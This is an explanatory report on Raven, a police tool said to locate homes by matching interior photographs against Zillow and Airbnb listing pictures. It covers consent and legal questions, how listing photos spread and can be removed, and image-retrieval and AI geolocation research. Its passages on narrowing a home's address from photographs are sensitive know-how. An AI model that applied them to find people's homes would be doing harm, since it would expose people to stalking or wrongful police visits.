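# Zillow and Airbnb listing photographs as the data behind Raven, a police geolocation tool

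## What Raven uses, and what is in dispute

Raven is an artificial intelligence tool that police in the United States use to work out where a home is from a photograph of its interior. It draws on pictures that estate agents and homeowners posted to attract customers on Zillow, where Americans look for homes to buy or rent, and on Airbnb, where hosts offer rooms and whole homes for short stays.

In October 2026 the technology news outlet 404 Media reported on Raven and raised a controversy over consent and data collection. In November the magazine The Nation published an essay describing large collections of individually harmless listings as surveillance infrastructure. Neither article was available for this report, so it is unclear how the pictures were obtained, how many there are, whether Zillow or Airbnb agreed to their use, and how often the tool is right.

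If Zillow licensed the pictures, most of the objections to copying would no longer apply, but the people living in the houses would have just as much reason to object. If the tool is right one time in ten, its output is a tip for a detective to check and does not justify knocking on a door. It is also unclear what "draws on" means in practice. A developer could store the pictures and compare each new photograph with them, or could use them only to train a model to predict locations. The first reading seems more natural for a tool meant to find a particular home, and the discussion below assumes it.

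A listing photograph is a picture of a property that someone publishes to sell it, rent it out or take bookings for it. A reference collection is a set of photographs whose locations are known, and a query photograph is a new picture whose location someone wants to find. Scraping means using software to copy data from websites in bulk.

All this is well documented for hotel rooms. *Hotels-50K* (Stylianou, Xuan and colleagues, 2019) presents a reference collection of 1,027,871 images from 50,000 hotels, built to help investigators recognise the rooms in which traffickers photograph their victims. The researchers scraped most of the images from travel websites such as Expedia. The rest came from TraffickCam, a phone app through which travellers submit pictures of their own rooms. Professional photographers take the promotional pictures in excellent light and in the hotel's nicest rooms, while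 the travellers' pictures include luggage and odd camera angles, which makes them much closer to the query photographs in real cases. Houses probably present the same mismatch, between an agent's photographs of tidied rooms and a later occupant's snapshots of those rooms in everyday use.

Researchers have also scraped Airbnb. For *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024), a study of socioeconomic bias in image-recognition systems, they collected pictures of family homes in 219 countries and territories in the spring of 2021. Their program downloaded the first five images of each property. They discarded hotels, the more expensive half of the listings in each region and any picture with a person in it, which left 118,690 images. A second collection made in the same way had 795,856. The study shows that a research team could gather more than 900,000 pictures of homes from one of the two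 sites, but it is not evidence of where Raven's pictures came from.

### Why a room is hard to place

A photograph taken outdoors usually contains several clues to its location. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), a study of how AI models infer addresses from pictures, lists many, including house-number plaques, street signs, the permit number on a parking sign, the colour scheme of a city's waste bins, the format of a number plate and the slope of a hill. Nearly all of these are missing from a photograph taken indoors with no window in frame.

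What remains is much less informative. *Computer Vision for Indoor Multimedia Geolocation* (Aftab and Scanlon, 2025) notes that hotel rooms have similar layouts, furniture and decor, and that renovations and changed camera angles make them harder to compare. The image file itself doesn't help much either. According to *Plug to Place* (Aftab, Adams and Scanlon, 2025), GPS is unreliable indoors, and online sharing and instant messaging frequently strip out the metadata, the hidden record that might otherwise include coordinates.

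The difference appears in tests of general-purpose AI models, which rely on what they have learned about the world and have no collection of known rooms to search. In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 6,152 street scenes from around the world and 2,929 pictures of businesses and other public places in the United States. Google Maps users had contributed the American pictures, many of which showed interiors. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right city for 44.1% of the street scenes and 26.4% of the American set, with median errors of 4.2 and 150.4 kilometres. The two sets differ in more than the number of indoor pictures, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of an indoor setting. However, a regression on the features the models reported also found that nearly all of them were less likely to name the right city when the setting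 was indoors.

Those were 2025 models, and newer ones are considerably better. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote that its models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, tested this ability for the investigative group Bellingcat, using 52 photographs that had never appeared online. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 within one kilometre of the right spot, and the best placed more than half within 25 kilometres. These results are impressive but still fall short of finding an address, because a circle with a radius of one kilometre can contain thousands of homes in an American city. Anthropic's claim also covered only outdoor photographs.

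Good scores on general geolocation tests do not show that a tool can locate living rooms, because test builders often leave interiors out. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests how AI models handle claims about a picture's location, uses an automated image check that marks anything other than a street scene as unusable. *MMLANDMARKS* (2025), a large collection of landmark pictures, has a separate training set that keeps 259,451 outdoor pictures and leaves out 51,210 indoor ones, on the suspicion that indoor images might be unsuitable for teaching a model about location.

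A room's interior contains some clues to its location, such as electrical sockets, whose design is standard within a country or region. Aftab and colleagues ran 44,630 travellers' photographs of hotel rooms through a system that finds a socket, identifies its type and looks up which countries use that type. At the strictest confidence setting, the system was right for 1,167 of 1,212 sockets, or 96%. But only about a tenth of the photographs showed a socket, and the type narrows the location to one country at best, and often only to a long list of them (46 countries use type A). Police who already believe that a room is in the United States would learn almost nothing from a socket.

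Since 2017 Europol, the European Union's police agency, has run a public appeal called Trace an Object, in which it publishes objects cut from the background of child sexual abuse images and asks whether anyone recognises them. Europol uses the appeal when other avenues are exhausted. An Australian version followed in 2021, and its images contain only the object to be identified, according to *About Stop Child Abuse*, a page by ACCCE, the national centre that runs it. By November 2023, the public had sent Europol almost 28,000 tips, and investigators had identified a country in 217 instances, according to INHOPE's *What is Trace an Object*. By 2026, 31 victims had been identified through anonymous tips, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol identifies 12 children amid over 300 exploitation datasets analysed* (2026). As a way to find rooms, the appeal is slow and mostly identifies only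 the country.

Aftab and colleagues describe two general approaches to locating a picture. Researchers search a large and representative reference collection for the closest match if one exists, and otherwise rely on universal cues such as landmarks or the angle of the sun. With a collection, they only have to determine whether the room is already on file and, if so, which one it is, which is far easier than working out where in the world it might be. But a search cannot find a room that nobody has photographed for the collection. It can also return the wrong room, since different floors or hallways of one building often look nearly identical, as Lindenberger, Sarlin and colleagues (2026) observe in *FlexGlue*, and matching software readily finds confident matches between places that merely look alike.

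Listing photographs are useful because they show the insides of ordinary homes in good light and come with a location attached. A listing for a house on sale normally gives the street address. Airbnb slightly randomises the position it shows for a listing, or did when researchers collected Berlin listings in 2017 for *Constructing Urban Tourism Space Digitally* (2018). A match to an Airbnb photograph might therefore identify only the neighbourhood, and someone would still have to find the exact address.

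### One house, four moments

A hypothetical three-bedroom house in Ohio, with an arched window beside its brick fireplace, helps show who is affected and when.

In 2018 the owner decides to sell. The estate agent sends a photographer, who takes 25 pictures, and the agent publishes them with the address. They appear on Zillow and, through automatic sharing between sites, in several other places. The seller is happy with this because more viewers mean a better price.

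A buyer moves in that autumn. The pictures now show the inside of the buyer's home, although the buyer posted nothing and may not know they are still online. Somebody copies the pictures into a reference collection, either before or after the sale.

Six years later the buyer moves away and rents out the house. In 2026 the tenant posts a picture of a friend on the sofa, with the fireplace and part of the window behind. The post gives no address, and the tenant has no reason to think the picture reveals it. Assuming that it doesn't would be a little optimistic even without a reference collection. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models and found 61% accuracy on images resembling social media content, but poor results on generic street views. But a brick fireplace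 would offer few clues to a model working from general knowledge.

Suppose the police are then looking for the friend, and the tenant's post is the most recent trace they have. They submit its photograph to the tool, which compares it with the stored pictures. Systems of this kind usually turn each image into a list of numbers and look for similar lists. The top result is the 2018 listing, which gives the police an address.

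The match only connects a fireplace photographed in 2026 with one photographed in 2018. It does not show who lives in the house now, or whether the friend lives there or visited once. If the builder put the same fireplace and window into six houses on the street, the match may be to the wrong house, and officers could go to the home of a family who appear in neither picture.

### Three separate questions

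Arguments about a tool like Raven tend to run together three questions that the invented house keeps apart.

Whether the copying was lawful depends largely on how the copier got the pictures, which is one of the unknowns in Raven's case. The question concerns the copier, the photographer or agent who may own the copyright, and the website with its terms of use, and has little to do with the buyer or the tenant.

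The consent dispute is mainly about whether a seller who agreed to an advertisement also agreed to everything that later happens to the pictures. The buyer agreed to nothing. The tenant chose to publish a picture, but not the one in the listing. Neither picture reveals much by itself, since the listing gives only the address and the post shows only the friend. Combining them locates somebody, and none of the people involved agreed to that.

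The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024), which sixteen privacy authorities endorsed, says that a website's contract with a scraper cannot by itself make the scraping of personal data lawful. The website also needs a lawful basis for allowing it, must be open about what it allows, and must obtain consent where the law requires it. The statement adds that personal information remains subject to privacy law in most jurisdictions even when anyone can see it. This is of limited help to the buyer in Ohio, because none of the sixteen authorities is American and the statement covers only personal data. One would first have to decide whether a photograph of an empty living room counts as personal data when it can be used to find a person.

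Whether the police may run the search is a question about the powers of the state, and in the United States it begins with the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. The answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. A court might find that a company broke a website's terms when it collected the pictures and still allow the police to use the result. Even if every picture were properly licensed, a judge might still ask why officers searched photographs of people's homes without a warrant.

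## How photographs of a home reach the listing sites and stay there

The invented house in Ohio would have reached Zillow in the usual way for a home on sale. According to *New Homebuyers versus Old Listing Photos*, a homebuying.realtor guide for recent homebuyers, the agent submits the photographer's pictures and the property's details to a multiple listing service, features the listing on their own website, and markets it on other platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. The pictures soon appear on dozens of websites.

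Most sellers never see the multiple listing service, or MLS. It is an organisation of brokers (the firms and licensed individuals under whom agents work) who have agreed to share their listings with each other through a database it runs. Brokers set up the first MLSs in the late 1800s and shared listings in person, on index cards and in printed books, according to RESO's *What is an MLS and How Many MLSs Are There?*, a guide by the body that writes the industry's data standards. A seller's agent lets every rival in the area bring buyers to the house, and gets the same access to the rivals' listings in return.

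Zillow is an advertising site that, like Realtor.com and Redfin, gets some of its listings from MLSs. The automatic transfer of a listing from an MLS or broker to such sites is called syndication. RESO says that property details, photographs and the agent's marketing comments usually become public, while private information about the seller and instructions for showing the house stay among the brokers.

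The public sites may pass a listing on to other sites, which puts it well beyond the control of the agent who first entered it, according to homebuying.realtor. Zillow also has agreements with Redfin and Realtor.com to syndicate rental listings, according to Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025. Some copying between sites allegedly happens without an agreement. CoStar, which owns the rental site Apartments.com, has sued Zillow for copyright infringement, and Online Marketplaces' *Zillow CEO Fires Back, Vows to Execute Despite "External Noise"* puts the number of photographs at issue at more than 47,000.

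A seller who objects can keep the listing off the internet. RESO says brokers can still receive it through the MLS and show it to buyers more discreetly. This is probably the most effective control anyone in the chain has, because it takes effect before there is anything online to copy. But few sellers are likely to give up the extra viewers an online listing brings.

### Several hundred sets of rules

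There is no national MLS. RESO tracked 489 MLSs in the United States as of July 2026. The consultancy T3 Sixty counted 484 at the end of 2025, down from a peak of roughly 850 in 2015, according to Real Estate News' *MLS, local association counts drop as consolidation accelerates* (2026). The decline comes mostly from mergers. In New York State, the number fell from 17 to 11 during 2025. RESO's and T3 Sixty's counts can differ because some MLSs share a platform, and a list may count the platform once or count each member. MichRIC, one such platform, contains 12 independent MLSs.

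Each MLS sets some of its own rules. Those that belong to Realtor associations also follow National Association of Realtors policies, but the terms for sending listings to public sites still vary by MLS. Photographs that would come down after a sale in one county might therefore stay up in the next. To find out what will happen, a buyer has to learn which MLS took the listing and what it agreed with each website.

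Although there are 484 MLSs, the 20 largest serve half of all subscribers (the agents who use them). RESO says that MLSs supply data to technology partners with the approval of their member brokers. In principle, a company building a reference collection could therefore obtain listings from half the country's subscribing agents through 20 agreements, without scraping any websites. It would first have to persuade the brokers, who might be reluctant to tell their clients that the police were getting the pictures.

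### After the sale

After a sale, the seller's agent closes the listing in the MLS. In an archived National Association of Realtors article, Lynne Freda, an agent in New York State, says that most MLSs require this within 24 hours and fine agents who are late. Closing the listing lets other agents know that the house is no longer for sale, but it does not automatically remove the pictures from every website. Accounts from two local associations show how much the outcome can vary.

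*Get My Home Pics Off the Internet!* is undated advice to agents from Berkshire Realtors, an association in western Massachusetts. The association's agreement with Zillow and Trulia, another site in the Zillow group, requires them to remove all but one photograph, typically of the outside, when a property sells. Its agreement with ListHub, which distributes listings to other sites, requires the removal of every photograph. Both agreements apply only to pictures that arrived through the association's data feed, so they would not cover those an agent uploaded by hand. The terms may have changed since the advice was written, but it is evidence that a local association can get a company of Zillow's size to agree to remove interior photographs.

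Agents in San Francisco can ask their MLS to mark a listing's photographs as private, and other websites may take up to 24 hours to pick up the change. The San Francisco Association of Realtors (SFAR) warns in its help page *What if I've marked my photos as private* that pictures may stay up if the request comes after the listing has closed, because many sites stop updating closed listings. The agent then has to contact each of those sites separately. SFAR says it is working with the sites on this and admits that the process is not flawless.

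The two accounts are compatible because the Berkshire agreement makes the sale trigger removal, whereas the San Francisco agent is sending a new instruction to websites that have stopped checking for one. An agent who marks the pictures as private before closing the listing should have a better chance of getting them removed. It is unclear how often full sets of interior photographs stay online across the country. DeleteMe's *Zillow Redaction Guide* says that images and floor plans are frequently still available after a sale. DeleteMe sells a service for removing personal information from the internet, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but estate agents probably wouldn't advise buyers about it if it were rare.

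The MLS keeps its own copy too. Berkshire Realtors urges agents not to delete photographs of sold homes, because other agents and appraisers use them to value similar homes. Deletion would do little for the buyer anyway, since the hundreds of websites that may have carried the listing have already saved the pictures in their own databases. The association instead recommends changing the listing's distribution setting so that the MLS excludes it from the internet. This removes the listing and its photographs from searches for sold homes on brokers' websites and from other public displays that receive the MLS feed.

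Only a member of the MLS can make such a change, so the buyer in Ohio would have to ask the agent who acted for the seller in 2018. That agent has no obligation to the buyer, although homebuying.realtor says a polite request has a good chance of success. It also suggests that people still looking for a house add a condition to their offer asking the listing agent to remove the images from the MLS and from any public postings the agent controls. Even this may leave some pictures online, and a buyer competing with other offers may hesitate to add another condition.

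### What an owner can take down

Owners can remove photographs of their home from Zillow themselves. The owner creates an account, searches for the address, and follows the prompts to verify ownership, often called claiming the home. The owner can then edit the page, remove the photographs one by one and save the changes, according to SFAR. Changes on Zillow carry over to Trulia. The page and the address stay up, and Zillow treats the address as public information, according to DeleteMe.

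Owners can hide a home's photographs on Redfin by claiming the home, choosing to edit them and ticking "Hide listing photos". Redfin says a Google Street View image of the house then replaces them, and its instructions link to a way to get Google to blur that image too. Realtor.com lets owners remove photographs after proving ownership. According to homebuying.realtor, Realtor.com can also remove the whole property from the site within two days of a request.

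None of this is difficult, but the owner has to know which sites have the pictures and repeat the process for each one. If the pictures turn up elsewhere, Berkshire Realtors advises asking that website directly, since it probably didn't get them from the MLS.

The tenant in Ohio is worse off because, according to an old Zillow post, only the claimed owner or the current listing agent can remove photographs from a home's page. The tenant would have to persuade the landlord, who may prefer to leave the pictures up for the next time the house is for rent. The landlord may also have had new photographs taken before the tenant moved in, which would put more recent pictures of the same rooms online.

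These controls change what a website displays but do not delete copies that others have already saved. Suppose a developer copied the 25 pictures in the summer of 2018, and the buyer moved in that autumn and removed them from Zillow within a week. The removal would prevent further copying from that page, but the developer would still have its copies, and the buyer would have no obvious way of finding out about them. To get them deleted, the buyer would need the developer to accept removal requests, or to recheck the original pages periodically and delete its copies of any pictures that had been removed. It is unclear whether Raven's developer does either.

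The date of copying also affects which photographs a developer gets. A developer who copied listings continuously would get each home's full set of pictures while it was online. One who copied everything in a single pass would get the homes then on the market, plus whatever remained from earlier sales. For sold homes in the Berkshires, that remainder might be one photograph of the outside, which doesn't help in recognising a living room. Where websites had left old listings untouched, it might be full sets of interiors going back years. The chance that such a collection includes a particular house would then depend partly on what the local MLS had negotiated, which is unrelated to where the police need to search.

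### Airbnb normally shows an area

Airbnb listings don't go through an MLS. Hosts and guests typically generate the site's content, according to Airbnb's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for 2025. The host uploads the pictures of the home and decides how precisely the public map shows its location. Hosts therefore have considerably more control over their listings than a house buyer has over the seller's old pictures.

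By default, the map on an Airbnb listing shows a general area within about half a mile of the street address, according to Airbnb's *How to add your location* (2025). Hosts can choose to show a more specific location. Either way, guests receive the street address and any flat number only after Airbnb has confirmed their reservation.

Airbnb's pages differ on how exact the specific setting is. The 2025 article says the pin points toward the nearest cross streets without marking the exact spot. Airbnb's help page *Customize your map location* says the pin points to the listing's exact location. It also describes a separate option for hosts in Airbnb-friendly buildings, which are apartment blocks in an Airbnb programme. If these hosts show their precise location, Airbnb or the building may also promote the listing under the building's name and address. A match to one of those listings would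 identify the building, but the police would still have to find the right flat.

With the default setting, a match leaves many more homes to check. A circle with a half-mile radius covers nearly 0.8 square miles, which is roughly 1,600 homes in a suburb with 2,000 homes per square mile.

Someone might narrow down an Airbnb home's location in several ways. The listing may include a picture of the front of the house or the view from a window, which a searcher could compare with street-level imagery. The host may have advertised the same home on a competing site that shows its location differently (Airbnb's annual report mentions such cross-listing as a business risk). If the house was on the market a few years earlier, Zillow may have pictures of the same rooms with the address attached. A searcher could also book the home. These are all guesses about what a determined searcher could do, and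 there is no evidence that Raven does any of them.

Airbnb photographs may match later pictures of a home better than Zillow photographs do. Sellers normally take their furniture with them, so once a house has sold, its Zillow photographs show the previous owner's furniture, and only fixed features such as the fireplace, the windows and perhaps the floor are likely to reappear in later pictures. Airbnb hosts photograph the furniture that guests will use, so a guest's snapshot should show the same furniture as the listing, at least until the host redecorates.

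### How many homes the two sites cover

Zillow has a database of about 173 million US homes, according to Zillow Group, but not all of them have pictures of their interiors. Zillow also uses the database to estimate what homes are worth, including homes that are not for sale, and a home can have a page with no photographs, for example after the owner removes them all. The annual report does not include the number of homes with interior pictures. That number could be much lower than 173 million, since a house that last sold in 1985 may never have been listed online.

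The figure for rentals is closer to a count of actual advertisements. Zillow averaged 2.4 million active rental listings a month in 2025, ranging from single-family homes to large apartment complexes. Because listings are added and removed throughout the year, the number of different homes advertised that year was probably higher.

Airbnb had over 9 million active listings worldwide at the end of 2025, according to its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The company operates in more than 220 countries and regions, and the letter does not give a separate figure for the United States. One house can account for several listings, because hosts can offer single rooms. The figure also excludes inactive listings. Airbnb has removed more than 550,000 listings since it updated its quality system in 2023, and anyone who had copied those pages beforehand would still have the photographs.

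These figures describe what the two sites hold, and Raven's collection could be far smaller. Still, they suggest that Zillow would be the more useful source for a tool meant to find American homes, because all the homes in its database are in the United States and its sale listings normally include an address. Airbnb would add some homes that have not been on the market in decades.

### Who can control the pictures

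Whoever owns the home or manages the listing at the time mostly controls the listing photographs. The table shows what this means for each person involved. Its last column matters most for a reference collection, because earlier copies can remain even after a person uses every control in the third column.

| Person | How the pictures affect them | What they can control | What remains out of their hands |
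|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | The pictures show the seller's rooms and often the seller's belongings | Can keep the listing off the internet, or ask the agent to restrict the pictures before the sale closes | Onward copying once the listing is public, and the owner's tools on each site after the sale |
| Buyer | The pictures show the inside of what is now the buyer's home | Can claim the home and remove or hide pictures on the main sites; can ask the listing agent for help, or make removal a condition of the offer | The MLS's own archive and copies that others made earlier |
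| Tenant | The pictures may reveal where the tenant lives | Can ask the landlord to act, and can decide which pictures of their own to post | The home's page on Zillow, where a tenant has no power to remove pictures |
| Host | The pictures show the host's property, which may also be the host's home | Chooses the pictures and how precisely the public map shows the location | Copies that others have made, and what guests photograph |
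| Guest | The host's pictures may reveal where the guest stayed | Can decide which pictures of their own to post | The host's pictures and the map setting |
| Photographer | The pictures are the photographer's work, and seldom show the photographer | May hold the copyright, depending on the contract with the agent | The owner's and agent's tools for removing pictures from a home's page |

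## How a photograph of a room is matched to an address

A developer with a collection of listing photographs still needs a way to find the one that shows the same room as a new picture. It is unclear how Raven does this. Because it draws on listing photographs, it probably uses some version of image retrieval, a standard method in published research, but it could differ in any of the details below.

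In image retrieval, a neural network converts each picture in the reference collection into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the system stores with the picture's location. When someone submits a query photograph, the same network converts it too, and the system ranks the stored pictures by how closely their embeddings resemble the query's. A person then looks at the top results.

### Pictures as lists of numbers

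A computer stores a photograph as a grid of coloured dots. Comparing two photographs dot by dot works only if they are almost identical. If the tenant in Ohio stands a step to the left of where the agent's photographer stood in 2018, the fireplace shifts across the frame and nearly every dot changes, although a person would recognise the room at once.

A good embedding changes much less. It also contains far fewer numbers than the photograph. Stylianou and colleagues used 256 for each hotel picture, and *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), which describes a face-recognition system built at Google, used 128 for each face. The network learns to compute these numbers during training. Nobody decides in advance what each one stands for, and usually no single number means "has a fireplace".

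Each embedding is a short list of numbers, so a large collection is easy to store and search. At four bytes per number, the embeddings of a million pictures take up about one gigabyte, which would fit on a phone.

The location comes from the record stored with the matching reference photograph. *Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for locating photographs worldwide whose index stores each reference picture's coordinates alongside its embeddings. For a Zillow listing, the index would store a street address, and for an Airbnb listing, usually an approximate position. The system can therefore return an address in Ohio even if the network has not been trained to recognize anything about Ohio.

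If an owner asks for a photograph to be taken down, a developer could delete it but keep its embedding and address, and a search could still find the house with the same ranking. The owner could truthfully be told that the picture was gone. But nobody could then check the match by eye, so a developer has a good reason to keep the pictures too.

Each picture gets its own embedding, so a home with 25 listing photographs has 25 entries with the same address. A query photograph of the living room should match only the one or two entries that show that room. Chuzhoy and colleagues note that photographs taken inside and outside the same building can have very different embeddings.

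### Ranking by cosine similarity

The usual measure of resemblance between two embeddings is cosine similarity. For a query q and a reference picture r, the formula is:

cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (‖q‖ × ‖r‖)

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the direction of each list. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

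Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the query's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the collection contains three pictures, A, B and C, whose embeddings all have length 1. The query's embedding also has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing.

| Reference picture | Embedding | Dot product with the query | Cosine similarity | Rank |
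|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 | 1 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 | 3 |

With the lists drawn as arrows on paper, the query is about 16 degrees from A, 37 from C and 53 from B.

A score of 0.96 means that this particular network produced similar numbers for the two pictures, not that there is a 96% chance that A shows the right room. Another network might give the same pair 0.7.

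A ranking also always puts some picture first, even when the right house is missing. If nobody had copied picture A, C would come first with 0.80, and the order of the results would not reveal the gap. A developer can reduce this problem by setting a minimum score, much as Schroff and colleagues count two pictures of faces as the same person only if their embeddings are close enough. However, a high minimum discards correct matches taken in bad light, and a low one lets through different rooms that look alike.

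### Teaching a network which pictures belong together

To match photographs, a network should give similar embeddings to two pictures of the same room and clearly different embeddings to pictures of different rooms, even if those rooms have the same furniture. A network trained only to recognise objects might give similar embeddings to any two living rooms with a sofa and a fireplace.

One common way of training this is triplet loss, which Schroff and colleagues used for faces and Stylianou and colleagues adapted for hotels. Each training example consists of three pictures. The anchor is the starting picture, the positive shows the same place as the anchor, and the negative shows a different place. (In *FaceNet* the positive shows the same person.) The loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

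L = Σ max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

Here f(a), f(p) and f(n) are the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the negative. The first squared term is the distance between the two pictures of the same place, and the second is the distance between pictures of different places. The sum runs over all the training triplets. The constant α is the margin, which *Deep Metric Learning for Computer Vision* (2023) describes as the minimum separation between the two distances. Schroff and colleagues set it to 0.2.

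In the earlier example, the squared distance from the query to A is (0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.08, and to C it is 0.40. Suppose the query is the anchor, A shows the same room and C shows a different one. The formula gives 0.08 − 0.40 + 0.2 = −0.12, which is below zero, so the loss is zero and the network needs no correction.

Now suppose that C shows the same room and A is a lookalike from another house. The loss is 0.40 − 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.52. Training then adjusts the network slightly to move C closer to the anchor and A further from it. After many such adjustments, pictures of the same place tend to have similar embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so moving two pictures closer together also raises their score in the ranking.

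The margin also stops the network from reaching zero loss with the useless solution of giving every picture the same embedding. Both distances would then be zero, but the margin would leave a loss of 0.2 per triplet.

Training depends heavily on the choice of triplets. A brick fireplace and a tiled bathroom are so different that the loss soon reaches zero and the network stops learning from the pair. It learns much more from two living rooms with the same make of fireplace. Schroff and colleagues found it crucial to select difficult triplets, but the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same embedding. They therefore also used slightly easier negatives, which were further from the anchor than the positive was but still inside the margin.

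If both pictures in each matching training pair come from the same listing, the same sofa appears in both, and the network could learn to rely on the sofa. That would not help it find the house after the seller has moved out.

### From a shortlist to one room

A single embedding summarises a whole picture and loses much of the detail that distinguishes similar rooms. Many systems therefore use embeddings to produce a shortlist, then compare each shortlisted picture with the original in more detail.

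*AirRoom* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to room reidentification, which means finding a picture of the same room in a reference collection. The system ranks the collection by cosine similarity to the query and keeps the top five pictures. It then picks out the objects in each picture, along with patches containing an object and its neighbours. The neighbours help identify the room, because a desk could be in a dining hall but a desk with a computer and keyboard is probably in an office. The system compares these objects and patches with those in the query and keeps two candidates. Finally, it matches small points, such as the handles on a dresser, between the query and each candidate, and chooses the candidate with more matches.

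In the Ohio case, the ranking might return five living rooms with brick fireplaces. Comparing objects could rule out any rooms without an arched window beside the fireplace. Matching small points could then depend on the corners of the mantelpiece and the pattern of the bricks.

On one set of 105 rooms, with one reference picture per room, a standard network's embeddings alone ranked the right room first for 54% of queries. The full system, with its extra comparisons, raised this to 71%, and a better network for the initial ranking raised it to 94%. But choosing among 105 rooms is very different from choosing among millions of homes. The pictures also came from a simulator that renders three-dimensional scans of real interiors, and Yao and colleagues could not test the effect of rearranging the furniture, which is a serious gap for houses that have changed owners.

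The system in *AirRoom* returns a single room, whereas Stylianou and colleagues' test calls for a ranked list of the 100 most similar pictures. A list suits police work better because an investigator can reject the top result and consider the next. The investigator would compare features that are hard to move, such as a window or a join in the floor. A new sofa proves little, but a chimney on the wrong wall should be enough to reject a match, unless one picture is a mirror image. It is unclear whether Raven shows its users a list, a single address or a score, or whether anyone has to compare the pictures before acting.

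### Working from clues instead

Unlike image retrieval, which looks for a match among stored pictures, a vision-language model can estimate a location without any picture of the room on file. The model takes in pictures and text and answers in text. It infers the location from what is visible in the photograph and from associations learned in training, such as where a style of roof is common.

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents GeoTrace, a system that makes the process fairly easy to follow. It instructs a model to list the clues in a picture without guessing the location. The model then chooses a country, a state or province, a city, a neighbourhood and finally a street, searching the web along the way and stopping early if the evidence is too weak. In one example, the model read the signs of three businesses in an outdoor shopping centre and narrowed the location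 to the United States, then Texas, then Austin, and then the development where all three have branches.

GeoTrace was tested on 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, after famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location were removed. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash, it placed 25.7% of the pictures within one kilometre of the right spot and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, with a median error of 9.2 kilometres. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the figures were 17.0%, 48.4% and 28.9 kilometres. Stronger models are now available and would probably do better.

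Shi and colleagues examined which clues the Gemini model cited when it located a picture correctly. Signs appeared in 69% of the pictures it placed within one kilometre. For pictures it placed only roughly, the main clues were the type of environment, the vegetation and the climate, each present in at least three-quarters of cases. A photograph of a sofa and a fireplace would normally contain none of these clues.

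The same pattern helps explain why Grainge and colleagues found that models were much better at locating pictures resembling social media posts than ordinary street views. About 85% of the social-media-style pictures contained text.

*Doxing via the Lens* is a closer test of photographs taken around homes. Its researchers took 500 pictures with iPhones in six parts of California and asked 13 models where each was taken. They counted an answer as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres), the radius that California's privacy law uses to define precise location data. A circle of that size can hold hundreds of homes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were precise for 19.7% of the pictures and GPT-5's for 17.4%, compared with 6.0% for 268 non-experts. The models were less accurate for homes and their immediate surroundings than for pictures of people elsewhere. The researchers worked in public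 and semi-public places, so the study did not test photographs of living rooms either.

Indoor pictures are probably harder still. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates how difficult a picture will be to locate before choosing an approach. An indoor setting lowers a picture's score by 10 points, while a landmark raises it by 30. These weights reflect the researchers' judgement of what people find difficult and do not measure accuracy. The researchers also observe that a model asked directly about a picture with few clues tends to answer "unknown", which may well be the most sensible answer for a room with bare walls.

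Fittings such as sockets identify a country at best, but a view from a window can narrow the location much further, particularly if it includes a recognisable building. An envelope on a table could show the address. Finding such clues depends on luck, and someone who is careful about what they post can keep most of them out of their photographs.

### Why a listing picture can single out a home

If every clue in a room applied to one American home in ten, and the clues were independent, it would take eight of them to reduce the 173 million homes in Zillow's database to about two. Few rooms offer eight such clues, and real clues are correlated. Brick fireplaces and arched windows often occur together because the same builders put both into the same houses, so finding the second rules out fewer homes than it would if the two were independent.

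Narrowing the search this way requires knowing which homes have an arched window beside a brick fireplace. A general model has learned roughly where such houses are common, but probably not whether a particular address has these features. A collection of listing photographs contains that information for every home it covers.

A vision-language model could accurately describe a crack in the hearth of the Ohio house and be no closer to an address, because a crack is not specific to any state or city. But if the 2018 listing shows the same crack, it is about the best evidence a picture could provide. Inference relies on details that many places in one region share, while lookup relies on details that no other house has. Most homes have a few of these, such as the grain of a wooden floor or a badly hung door.

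The advantage disappears when a home is not in the collection. A vision-language model might then at least name the right region, or respond that the location is unknown.

The two methods can also be used together. The system in *GEO-Detective* can search the web for pictures that resemble the query, read the pages they appear on and pass what it finds to the model. With these clues, the system answered "unknown" less than half as often. In principle, a general-purpose AI agent with web search could find an old listing that is still online, even if nobody had built a private collection of homes. Taking listing photographs down would therefore still give an owner some protection.

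## How often such matching is right

The closest published evidence on how accurate a tool like Raven might be comes from tests of hotel-recognition systems, which researchers have spent about a decade building for trafficking investigations. As in a search for homes, the queries are amateur snapshots and most of the reference pictures are advertisements. The two tasks differ in other ways, some of which should make homes easier to find.

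### The first large test

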